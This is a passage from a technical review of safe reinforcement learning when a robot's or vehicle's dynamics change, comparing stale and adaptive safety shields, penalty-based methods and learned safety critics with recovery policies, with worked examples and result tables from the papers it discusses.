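Suppose the vehicle has a mass of 1 and drives straight at an obstacle at a speed of 2. With a braking force of F = 2, it needs 1 × 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 unit of distance to stop, and the shield reserves that much. If wear halves the braking force to 1, the vehicle needs 2 units, but a shield that hasn't been updated still reserves 1. It lets the vehicle get within 1 unit of the obstacle and then brakes as hard as it can. The vehicle has lost only half of its kinetic energy when it reaches the obstacle, and hits it at a speed of about 1.41.

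In general, a vehicle that starts to brake at the old stopping distance arrives with a fraction √(1 − a′/a) of its speed, where a = F/m is the old deceleration and a′ the new one. For a speed of 2 and an old reserve of 1, this gives:

| After the switch | Distance needed | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| F = 3, m = 1 | 0.67 | 0 (stops early) |
| F = 1.5, m = 1 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| F = 1, m = 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
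| F = 0.5, m = 1 | 4.00 | 1.73 |
| F = 2, m = 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.22 |

If the brakes lose a quarter of their force, the vehicle collides at half the speed it had when it started braking. The table assumes that the vehicle doesn't steer away and that γ = 1, which means the shield doesn't intervene until the margin is gone. A smaller γ makes the shield brake earlier, which reduces the impact speed and can prevent the collision.

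Stolz and colleagues trained their policies with F = 2 and m = 1. They then varied the braking force and the maximum accelerating force from 0.5 to 3.5, and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6. For each setting they ran five trained policies for 100 episodes each, under four conditions:

| Condition | Shield | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale shield | Old values | Unchanged | Collisions, mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle |
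| Repaired shield | New values | Unchanged | No collisions at any setting |
| Fine-tuned policy | New values | 200,000 more training steps | Reached the goal more often when acceleration was stronger; little effect elsewhere |
| Retrained policy | New values | Trained from scratch for 2 million steps | Much the same as fine-tuning |

The second condition matters most here because collisions stopped as soon as the shield had the correct numbers, even though the policy was still the one trained for the old vehicle. A Lagrangian agent would have had to relearn before it became safe.

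With weak brakes, the repaired shield intervened more often because the stopping distance was longer, and the vehicle reached the goal less often. With strong brakes, the repaired shield gave the vehicle more freedom, and it reached the goal more often than with the stale shield, which had kept an unnecessarily large distance. In most settings there was little left to improve by retraining, which Stolz and colleagues attribute partly to the simplicity of the vehicle.

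All of this depends on knowing the change. The repair copies the new mass and forces from the simulator, and because the simulated motion has no noise, the repaired shield's model is exact. Knowing the new values is realistic when an engineer fits a heavier load or a different brake and records it, but less realistic for wear, which nobody may have measured.

The experiment also changes the vehicle between episodes. If the brakes weakened during a drive, even an immediate repair could come too late. For example, a vehicle with a speed of 2 and a distance of 1.5 to the obstacle is safe with F = 2, where h = 0.5. If F then drops to 1, h becomes −0.5 and the vehicle can't brake in time, though steering might still avoid the obstacle.

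The designer could rule this out only by reserving enough distance for the weakest brakes that could ever occur. The highest safe speed at distance D from an obstacle is √(2FD/m), so if the brakes deliver F = 2, planning for F = 1 means driving 29% slower at every distance, and planning for F = 0.5 means driving at half speed. Stolz and colleagues similarly say that shields built to withstand bounded errors become overly cautious unless the bounds are tight, which rules out covering large changes this way.

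The shield's intervention rate seems to be an unreliable way to notice an unannounced change. A lighter vehicle or stronger acceleration raised the rate, but the vehicle reached its goal at least as often as before. If the brakes weaken and the shield isn't updated, it also detects its own failures poorly, because it still compares the policy's actions with the old stopping distance.

### Inferring the new dynamics from motion

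If nobody announces the change, the shield has to work it out from how the robot moves. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this for Safety Gym robots whose gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction vary from episode to episode. The agent does not observe these values. Its model predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

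ŝ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

The functions g are neural networks that stay fixed after pretraining. Only the weights b depend on the current dynamics. The agent estimates them from its observed movements by least squares, the method used to fit a line to data points. This takes a small calculation instead of further training. The policy takes b as an input, so the policy and the shield both adjust to the new dynamics.

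The shield samples several actions from the policy and scores each by its predicted outcome:

score = ν(prediction) − 2LΓ.

Here ν measures safety, for example as the distance to the nearest hazard, and L limits how fast ν can change as the state changes. Γ is the margin for prediction error, counted twice because both the robot's state and its surroundings may differ from the prediction. Suppose L = 1 and the model predicts a distance of 0.3. With Γ = 0.1 the score is 0.1 and the action passes, but with Γ = 0.2 the score is −0.1 and the shield rejects the action. The shield picks at random from the highest-scoring actions that pass. If none passes, it takes the action with the highest score.

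The margin Γ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. The method sorts the t past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the accepted failure rate. With 99 past errors and δ = 2%, this is the 98th smallest. The next error has at least a 98% chance of being no larger than this value if it comes from the same process as the earlier ones.

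A switch breaks that condition. If all 99 past errors were small and the model is suddenly far off, the first large error leaves Γ small and the second raises it. If there were 999 small errors instead, it would take 20 large ones to raise Γ. With a short memory, the margin therefore adapts faster to a switch but is noisier. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version of the method, which also adjusts the threshold over time, and their margin is an estimate based on recent errors.

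Their theorem limits the long-run average cost per step to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where ε̄ accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. If it always finds one, the limit is δ. At the 2% setting that is 20 units of cost in a 1,000-step episode, not far below the Safety Gym limit of 25. If ε̄ is 10%, the limit rises to 118 units. The theorem takes the accuracy of the error margin as given, and an average over infinitely many steps does not restrict a burst just after a switch.

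Kwon and colleagues trained the agent with hidden parameters between 0.3 and 1.7. They tested it on values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. They combined the shield with a change to training that steers the policy away from actions with a high predicted cost. Across four tasks, this combination gave the best balance of reward and cost, even though the methods they compared it with received the true hidden parameters as input. CPO also had low costs, but much lower reward. The shield alone did well too, but less consistently.

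There are two reasons for caution. First, Kwon and colleagues pretrained the model on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, collected with a trained PPO policy. PPO ignores the cost signal, so collecting this data on a physical robot would have caused collisions. Second, the parameters stay constant within each episode. If they changed mid-episode, the least-squares fit would mix movements from before and after the change until the old ones dropped out of the sample.

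The shield typically predicts only one or two steps ahead because prediction errors add up over longer horizons. Stolz and colleagues also predict a single step, but their h includes the stopping distance. If ν were only the distance to the obstacle, a one-step prediction would not show that a fast vehicle was unsafe until it was too close to stop.

### Bounds that come with a proof

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from the cautious end. Their shield initially assumes the worst that the designer considers possible, and allows more as measurements rule out the bad cases. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. The driver commands an acceleration u, but the train responds with

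a = θu + φ,

where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield keeps a lower bound θ_low and an upper bound φ_high. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train is certain to decelerate at a rate of at least θ_low B − φ_high, so the shield reserves a distance of

v² / (2(θ_low B − φ_high)).

In an invented example, a train travels at 20 metres per second and B = 1 metre per second squared. With θ_low = 0.5 and φ_high = 0.1, the guaranteed deceleration is 0.4 metres per second squared and the reserve is 500 metres. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.8 and lower φ_high to 0.05, the reserve shrinks to 267 metres, and the train can brake later.

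The designer uses a theorem prover to prove once that the rule is safe for any true bounds. At run time the shield only inserts the current bounds into the rule. Because measurements are noisy, each tightening of a bound has a small chance of being wrong, and the shield deducts that chance from a total safety budget ε. When the budget runs out, the shield stops tightening the bounds. The main theorem states that an entire run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

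An agent rewarded for speed could bias the statistics by learning to keep only the measurements that make the brakes look good. Feng and colleagues therefore hide the measured values from the agent when it chooses how many measurements to combine and how much budget to spend. They also prevent it from using the same measurement again in a later control cycle.

In their experiments the unknowns were the slope of the track, the position of a bridge and the intentions of another aircraft. The table gives the average number of crashes during training, followed by the return of the trained agent:

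| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Shield that never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 110.7 / 8.3 | 0 / 7.0 | 0 / 5.5 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 325.7 / 3.9 | 0 / 4.2 | 0 / −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 / 6.7 | 0 / 6.6 | 0 / 4.5 |

Both shields prevented every crash, and the adaptive one recovered most or all of the reward lost to caution. In the river task, the non-adaptive shield kept the robot from finding the bridge.

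This is strong evidence for learning about an unknown environment, but weakening brakes pose the opposite problem, because states that used to be safe become unsafe. Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. That is reasonable for unknown constants, because more data can only narrow down a fixed value. But suppose the shield has established θ_low = 0.8, with φ = 0, and θ then falls to 0.6. The train now needs 333 metres to stop, and the shield reserves only 267. New measurements won't help, because the algorithm replaces a bound only with a tighter one.

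A change between episodes is easier to handle. In the river and aircraft tasks, and in a version of the train task with varying tracks, each episode could have different unknowns, and the shield returned to its cautious bounds at the start of each one. The allowed failure probability was 10⁻⁷ per episode, so the total over 10,000 episodes would be at most one in a thousand. For brakes that can fail during a run, the shield would need a way to detect that its bounds no longer hold and to loosen them.

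### When the rules themselves stop making sense

Some shields use logical rules instead of numbers. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must be off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If so, a controller can always obey both rules, and the shield blocks any action that would break one of them or make it impossible to obey later.

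If high water and methane occur together, one rule requires the pump to be on and the other requires it to be off. The original specification does not define what the shield should do. Georgescu and colleagues add a monitor that checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, the system pauses the agent and searches for a weaker assumption that fits what just happened. It then tests whether any controller can still satisfy all the rules. If none can, the system also weakens a rule, such as by letting the pump stay off in high water if there is methane, and builds a new shield from the result.

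Georgescu and colleagues report near-optimal reward and perfect compliance with the logical rules on the mine pump and on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. But a repair can weaken a rule, and an agent can comply perfectly with the weakened rule while the mine floods. An algorithm has then decided which danger to accept. A person can read the rewritten rule, but may see it only after the system has acted on it. The monitor also reacts only after an assumption has been violated, and Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantees may no longer hold at that point.

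This method suits changes that cause something the designer had ruled out. Unlike the numerical methods, it does not estimate how large a change is. Brakes that lose a quarter of their force would trigger it only if someone had written down an assumption about stopping distances.

### What it costs to learn a shield from scratch

The adaptive shields described so far all start with pretrained functions, proved formulas or explicit rules. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with less knowledge. It knows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are. It counts the transitions it observes and calculates a range for each probability, and a new shield replaces the old one every 1,000 episodes.

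This probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent would then have at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps by acting as safely as possible. If no action meets that threshold, the shield allows those whose chance is within one percentage point of the highest.

A shield can treat a range of probabilities cautiously or optimistically. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the designer tolerates 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% and allows it. Brorholt and colleagues use the robust version by default. It can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one that the agent has hardly tried, and a blocked action produces no new data. They therefore let the agent take a random action on 5% of steps without consulting the shield. In two of the five test environments, agents without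 these unshielded actions missed better routes.

The shield starts with no data, so almost every action looks unsafe. For the first 1,000 episodes it mostly falls back on the least dangerous options, and the agent learns a policy suited to them. The first update then changes the set of allowed actions considerably. In three of the environments, the reward dropped after this update and recovered as the policy adapted. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent "effectively experiences a different environment". Replacing a shield can therefore itself be a switch, even if nothing in the outside world has changed.

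The learned shields prevented many unsafe episodes. In an environment called crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip. Without a shield, 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. A learned shield reduced this to 0.0%, but the reward also fell, from 9.57 to 5.12. In another environment, gravity, the agent collects checkpoints near a well that can pull it in. Without a shield, 99.2% of episodes were unsafe, even though each crash carried a penalty. The learned shield reduced this to 3.9%, and an "oracle" shield, which uses the true probabilities, reduced it to 4.5%.

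In gravity, the learned shield was slightly safer than the oracle because it was much more restrictive. This was not a useful improvement, since its policy earned a reward of 8.27 and the oracle's earned 19.86. In an aircraft environment, the learned shield was slightly riskier than the oracle. States that the agent had visited frequently had narrow ranges and looked safe by comparison, so the shield kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route.

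How far ahead the shield looks also matters a great deal. These are the results for gravity:

| Steps considered | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In crossroads, a shield with a 75-step lookahead was no better than no shield. The agent still took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe.

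Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment never changes, so none of these figures describe recovery from a switch. Their method would probably recover slowly, because it keeps every transition it has counted. For example, an action might have led to a slip in 10 of 1,000 attempts before a switch raises the true rate from 1% to 20%. If the estimate is the fraction of attempts that ended in a slip, it takes another 267 attempts to reach 5%, the risk at which the shield would block the action. About 53 of those attempts end in a slip. The range around the estimate would help little, because it narrows as data accumulate and would be narrowest just when the estimate is wrong.

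Discarding old counts would speed this up, but the agent would need a way to determine when to do it. More frequent updates do not always help. When Brorholt and colleagues updated the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 3.9% to 0.0% in the gravity environment but rose from 8.3% to 12.9% in the aircraft environment.

### Overriding an action or penalising it

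Because a model can be wrong in all these ways, overriding actions may no longer be better than penalising them. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using the same definition of danger. Its agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a planar quadrotor (a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions). Each agent chooses a control input and how long to hold it. Longer holds reduce communication but make it easier to lose balance.

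Before each action, the shield predicts the tilt at the end of the hold. If the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold (8.6 degrees for the pendulum), the shield hands control to a simple feedback controller that the designer calculated in advance, and uses the shortest possible hold. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. The Lagrangian agent gets the same prediction, but a predicted violation only reduces its reward, by a multiplier that rises when more than 1% of actions lead to a predicted violation.

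The table gives the percentage of time steps on which the actual tilt exceeded the threshold, with the standard deviation over three seeds:

| System | Lagrangian, best checkpoint | Lagrangian, end of training | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95 ± 3.81 | 43.49 ± 48.55 | 0 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.26 ± 0.20 | 0 |
| Planar quadrotor | 35.40 ± 5.86 | 59.35 ± 12.54 | 0 |

The pendulum's standard deviation is larger than its average, so the three runs must have ended very differently. The quadrotor's result is more consistent, but much worse than the multiplier's 1% target. The penalty failed to hold the constraint even though the tasks never changed and the agent had a million steps to learn it.

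The low percentages of violating steps for the cart understate the failures. An episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, which is also the safety threshold, so each fall can add at most one violating step. Haroon and colleagues note that many episodes with the final Lagrangian models ended early.

The zeros also need qualifying because they describe a policy together with its shield, while the Lagrangian policy ran without one. A fairer measure of what the policies themselves had learned is how often they proposed an action that the prediction flagged. At the end of training, this was 65.65% for the Lagrangian quadrotor policy and 12.23% for the shielded one. For the pendulum, it was 41.95% for the Lagrangian policy and 0.51% for the shielded one. Training behind a shield therefore seems to have produced safer policies, at least on these systems, though the shielded agents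 were also penalized for each override.

Haroon and colleagues prove that, for a linear approximation of the system, each intervention by the backup controller keeps a weighted measure of the whole state from growing. This is weaker than their claim that the shielded agent has zero violations "by construction", because the tilt alone can still grow briefly while the overall measure falls. They say so in an appendix, and base the stronger claim on their test results. The proof does not apply to a more complex drone that moves in three dimensions. On that drone, neither the shielded agent nor a Lagrangian agent with a different learning algorithm had any violations, so a penalty can also prevent them.

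Haroon and colleagues tested stale shields by changing the mass of each system by up to 30% while leaving the shield at its old settings. The shielded agents stayed stable. With a cart system at 70% of its normal mass, the shield intervened on 13.91% of actions and the average hold fell by 37%, but performance recovered fully at 130% of normal mass.

The vehicle with weak brakes had less margin for error than the cart because its shield relies on the full stopping capacity. The cart's shield intervenes at a tilt of 12 degrees, while its backup controller reaches maximum force only at about 30 degrees. The controller also readjusts its force after every short hold, which compensates for part of the error in the model. This slack reduces performance somewhat when nothing has changed, but it gives time to notice a change. The slack needed depends on how large a change the designer expects, and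 a 30% change in mass is mild compared with brakes losing half their force.

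## Recovery policies: safety critics carried over to changed tasks

The shield on the cart with the pole relied on a backup controller that the designer had calculated in advance. Designers cannot do this for many robots, such as those whose only sensor is a camera. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar arrangement with learned parts. A safety critic predicts the risk of a violation, and a recovery policy takes over when that risk is too high. Researchers have also reused safety critics in new tasks and environments, so that an agent needs fewer new accidents to learn what is dangerous.

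### Recovery RL, step by step

Before the agent attempts its task, the researchers collect recorded steps that include violations. For the navigation tasks, they placed a simulated robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. Each record contains a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and a label c, which is 1 if s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. Training moves the critic's prediction Q(s, a) towards the target

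y = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

by reducing the squared error ½(Q(s, a) − y)². Here a′ is the action the agent would take in s′. In a violating state the target is 1. In any other state it is the predicted risk at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γ_risk. Risk therefore spreads backwards from a collision to the actions that led to it. An episode ends at its first violation, so without discounting, Q would be the probability that the episode ends in one.

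The task policy then starts learning to maximize reward alone. At each step it proposes an action, which the agent executes if the predicted risk Q(s, a) is at most a threshold ε_risk. Otherwise the recovery policy, which learns to minimize predicted risk, chooses the action. The critic and both policies continue to learn from the new steps.

The threshold also determines how early the recovery policy takes over. If a violation is certain k steps ahead, Q is γ_risk to the power k. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ_risk = 0.8 and ε_risk = 0.3. Q is then 0.33 five steps before a certain collision and 0.26 six steps before it, so the recovery policy has five steps to prevent it. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would give it ten steps, but would also rule out any action with a 15% chance of a violation at the next step.

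When the recovery policy intervenes, the task policy learns from a relabelled record that pairs the action it proposed with the outcome of the recovery action. This teaches it that risky proposals do not advance the task. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed a task. The safety critic instead learns from the action the robot executed.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. They scored each method by the ratio of its successes to its violations, after adding one to both. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. Most of the other methods, including a Lagrangian one, had the same pre-trained critic, so the advantage came from how the agent used it.

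Leaving out the pre-training did far more harm than leaving out the later updates of the critic and the recovery policy. That result applies to an unchanged environment, because the offline data came from the same environment in which the agent then learned its task. After a change in dynamics, it is the later updates that correct the critic.

### What survives a switch

Because the critic's target contains no reward, a new goal leaves the critic right until the policy moves. The policy matters because it chooses a′. Suppose that in the next state the robot can stay in the middle of a corridor, with a risk of 0.02, or cut a corner, with a risk of 0.28. With γ_risk = 0.8, an old task policy that cuts the corner 10% of the time gives the preceding action a risk of

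0.8 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.28) = 0.037.

If a new goal makes the robot cut the corner 90% of the time, the true risk is 0.20, more than five times the critic's outdated prediction. The threshold limits this error, because the recovery policy takes over whenever an action's predicted risk is above 0.3, whatever the agent's goal. Predictions for actions that lead straight into a wall hardly depend on the policy. A more serious problem is a goal in a part of the environment that the data never covered.

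A change in dynamics can make the critic and the recovery policy wrong at the same time. For example, braking a vehicle might have a risk of 0.05 on a dry road and 0.6 on ice, while swerving has a risk of 0.2 on a dry road and 0.3 on ice. On ice, a critic trained on the dry road still allows braking when the task policy proposes it. If a different proposal triggers the recovery policy, that policy also brakes, because it learned to choose the action with the lowest predicted risk. The recovery policy therefore offers no independent protection against the critic's mistakes.

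Even a fully adapted critic may flag danger too late. With the settings above, the recovery policy has five steps to prevent a collision. If the vehicle now needs eight steps to stop, an action that inevitably leads to a collision eight steps later has a Q of only 0.17, so the agent executes it. Besides adapting the critic, the designer would have to change the threshold or the discount factor.

Old data slow the critic's correction. In a task where the robot pulls a block from among others, the agent starts with 20,000 offline records, and its critic trains on random samples of 1,000. If the dynamics change when online training begins, then after 1,000 steps only about 48 records in each sample come from the new conditions. Any online experience gathered before the change would lower that number.

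Thananjeyan and colleagues also tried a recovery policy that plans with a learned model of the dynamics and uses the critic to score its plans. It did much better at extracting blocks. They suggest this may be because it can compensate for errors in the critic. Such a model also becomes inaccurate when the dynamics change, but every movement provides data to correct it, while a critic learns about danger mainly from rare violations.

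To find out which part had failed, they counted how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred:

| Task | Recovery policy without a model | Recovery policy that plans |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Block extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Block extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot with a camera | 0% | not run |

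A high percentage means that the critic usually detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the danger every time. Violations that follow a late warning are counted as failures of the recovery policy, so the count overstates how well the critic performs. These tasks were all fixed, but the same count after a task change would help an engineer decide whether to repair the critic or the recovery policy first.

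### Two transfer experiments from 2020

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) tested a safety critic carried over to a changed task. Their method, SQRL, has no recovery policy. The agent samples several actions, discards those whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. Training also uses a Lagrange multiplier to make the policy propose fewer risky actions.

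An SQRL agent first learns an easier task in a setting where failures do no harm, then fine-tunes on a harder one. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then the reward was changed to require 0.4. It fell in about 5% of cases while learning the faster gait. An agent trained with the standard algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), without a safety critic, fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, SQRL's fall rate was 1%. In another task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube further than before. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but SAC performed better at the task.

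Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a change in dynamics by increasing foot friction by 25%, and report that the method still works. They prove that every policy during fine-tuning stays within the risk threshold if the critic is exactly right and its training data cover everything the agent later encounters. But the critic estimates risk under the pre-training dynamics, so the proof applies much better to a new target speed than to new friction.

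Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, put the caution into planning. Their agent, CARL, trains several models of the dynamics on a range of source environments. Each model predicts the next state and the probability of a catastrophe. In the target environment the agent searches for the action sequence A with the highest value of

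R(A) − λ g(A),

where R(A) is the predicted reward. To obtain g(A), the agent works out for each planned step the share of models that give a catastrophe a probability above β = 0.5, and adds up these shares. If two of five models predict a collision at one step, that step contributes 0.4. The weight λ is so large that a predicted catastrophe outweighs almost any reward. All the models learn from the same pooled data, which cannot settle how a new environment will respond, so their predictions vary widely at first. The agent therefore starts out careful and becomes bolder as data from the target environment narrow the range of predictions.

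The agent had ten episodes to adapt in the first three settings below, and fifteen rounds of 35 episodes in the last:

| Setting | Source environments | Hardest target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Length 0.4 to 0.8 | Length 2.5 | Nearly every episode still failed, but later than with other methods |
| Car turning a corner | Width 0.05 to 0.1 | Width 0.2 | Only CARL completed the turn |
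| HalfCheetah | Various joints disabled | A different joint disabled | Reward about 1,400, with the fewest catastrophes |
| Hand rotating two balls | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | Ball size 0.029 | Fewest drops |

On the cheetah, the same kind of planner without the catastrophe penalty reached a reward of nearly 1,200. A variant of CARL that guarded only against low reward reached 750, so a separate safety signal made a large difference. The approach reached its limit on the pole, an environment so different from the source environments that caution delayed the failures but could not prevent them.

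### MESA: a critic trained to adapt

A safety critic that learns from many environments at once may learn a compromise that fits none of them. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a critic to adapt quickly. It assumes that the same states remain unsafe after the change but that different actions now lead to them, as when a robot's joint loses power.

MESA has three phases. The first uses recorded data from several earlier environments and a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning. For each environment i, the algorithm takes one trial step that would improve the critic's weights ψ on that environment's data:

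ψᵢ′ = ψ − α ∇Lᵢ(ψ),

where Lᵢ is the critic's error there and α the step size. It then adjusts ψ to reduce the sum of the errors Lᵢ(ψᵢ′) that remain after the trial steps. The resulting starting weights may not suit any one environment, but a short correction improves them a lot.

In the second phase, the critic adapts to the changed environment using a small set of records from it. This takes 500 gradient steps, or 100 in the navigation tasks, although the first phase trains the critic to adapt in only one. The recovery policy also learns from these records, which helps keep the critic and recovery policy from both being stale. In the third phase, the agent learns its task with Recovery RL while the critic and recovery policy keep updating.

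Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulated environments. Two are navigation tasks in which the robot's response to commands varies. In the third, a cart balances a pole of length 1, while the earlier data came from poles of length 0.4 to 0.8. The last two use the HalfCheetah and the Ant with disabled joints, and a violation occurs when the cheetah's head or the Ant's torso touches the ground. These two tasks test safety after damage better than the speed limit that Coursey and colleagues used, because a damaged robot can stay under a speed limit by barely moving.

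| Task | Earlier environments | Records from each (violations) | Records from the changed one (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20 to 25 | 10,000 (680) | about 100 (15) |
| Navigation 2 | 20 to 25 | 10,000 (1,200) | about 200 (36) |
| Pole on a cart | 20 | 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
| Ant | 3 | 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

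The baselines for MESA were SAC, CARL, and two other versions of Recovery RL. One version trained its critic only on data from the changed environment. The other, "Multi-Task", trained its critic on pooled data from all the earlier environments and then fine-tuned it for as many steps as MESA. The difference between MESA and Multi-Task therefore shows the benefit of meta-learning.

MESA cut violations by up to half and earned about as much reward as the best competing method. The benefit was largest on the cheetah and the Ant. On the cart, MESA performed about as well as the alternatives, and in the navigation tasks Multi-Task came close to it. Luo and colleagues suggest that the safe behaviours in the navigation tasks barely change with the dynamics, so pooled data are enough. CARL did best in the first navigation task but made little progress in the second. It also had few violations on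 the cheetah and the Ant, but it hardly learned to run in either.

Luo and colleagues also tested cheetahs whose joints kept 50% to 95% of their power, after meta-training only on complete joint failures. MESA again had fewer violations and more reward than Multi-Task. They present both as curves averaged over five seeds, without totals.

Those violation curves start only in the third phase. The second-phase records, collected in the changed environment, contain another 2,400 violating steps for the cheetah and 11,200 for the Ant. Episodes did not end at a violation during this data collection, so many of these steps may come from a robot lying on the ground. MESA still did well on the cheetah with a quarter of the records (ten episodes, or about 600 violating steps at the same rate), but not with an eighth. The comparison with the other versions of Recovery RL is fair because they used the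 same records, but a cumulative count from the moment of the switch would have to include the second-phase violations.

A robot that has just lost power in a joint has no such records. Luo and colleagues suggest using accident logs from earlier deployments, which could provide records for the first phase but not the second. They collected the second-phase records by running a random policy on the robot, which may be acceptable in simulation but could damage a real machine. Their agent also learns its task from scratch in the changed environment. The experiment therefore tests whether knowledge of danger carries over, but not what happens to a previously working policy when the dynamics change without warning.

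### The price of pessimism

MESA's critic overestimates risk at first. Luo and colleagues consider this an advantage because it prevents violations early on, and the critic becomes less pessimistic as the agent gains experience. They attribute the overestimate to datasets that "largely consist of constraint violations", but in their own counts, violating steps make up only 3.5% to 28% of the records from earlier environments. A better explanation is that the critic predicts the risk under the policies that collected the data. Those policies were random or only partly trained, and an action that is safe for a careful agent is risky if random actions follow it.

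Srinivasan and colleagues had this problem early in training, when their critic rejected most safe actions. They trained the critic mainly on recent episodes in which it was already filtering the agent's actions, so that safe actions would usually be followed by other safe actions. This also led to a much higher reward on the four-legged robot's faster task.

Pessimism is hard to unlearn because the agent collects data only on the actions it takes. If the critic predicts a risk of 0.02 for an action whose true risk is 0.5, the agent takes the action and soon has accidents that correct the estimate. If it instead predicts 0.5 for an action whose true risk is 0.02, the agent never takes the action and gets no direct evidence that it is safer than predicted. The estimate can still fall, because the neural network generalises from similar actions that turned out safe. If each update lowers it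 by 5%, it takes 32 updates to fall below a threshold of 0.1, and until then the agent cannot do anything that requires the action. The robust shields of Brorholt and colleagues had the same weakness, which was why some of their agents' actions bypassed the shield.

Too much caution can also cause violations. When Zhang and colleagues lowered CARL's β from 0.5 to 0.25, each model predicted a catastrophe on less evidence, and the car often did not make the turn. It then occasionally hit other road boundaries that it had not encountered in training.

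The right amount of pessimism depends on how much harm a violation does. For a robot that breaks when it falls, avoiding one fall may be worth a few hundred wasted episodes. If violations are minor and the limit allows some of them, a brief period of exploration may be better. Pessimism is also less useful after a change that makes the environment safer, because a pessimistic start then gives up reward and prevents few violations.

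*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a critic that deliberately overestimates risk. Training raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions stored in the replay buffer. In a fixed environment, this discourages untested behaviour. Just after the dynamics change, however, the buffer contains actions from the old conditions, so training lowers the predicted risk of familiar actions that may have become dangerous.

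### Safety critics since 2025

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which is designed to be pessimistic only where necessary. For each record, the algorithm calculates how strongly that record could still change the critic's parameters, and treats a large value as a sign of uncertainty. It adds more pessimism where uncertainty is high, and doubles the amount if the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain actions, it also creates artificial training targets by interpolating between similar actions with more reliable predictions.

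Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations, but that figure depends on the comparison. The table gives reward, then cost, for four of their six tasks. DDPG is the base algorithm without a constraint.

| Task | DDPG | Standard critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
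| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

USC's cost is nearly 40% below DDPG's in the two button tasks. Compared with the standard safety critic, its cost is 11% lower in CarGoal2, about the same in CarButton1 and 56% higher in CarButton2. USC improves reward more clearly, earning three times as much as the standard critic in CarButton2. Its critic's cost gradients, which are used to make the policy safer, were also 83% more accurate than the standard critic's in CarGoal2.

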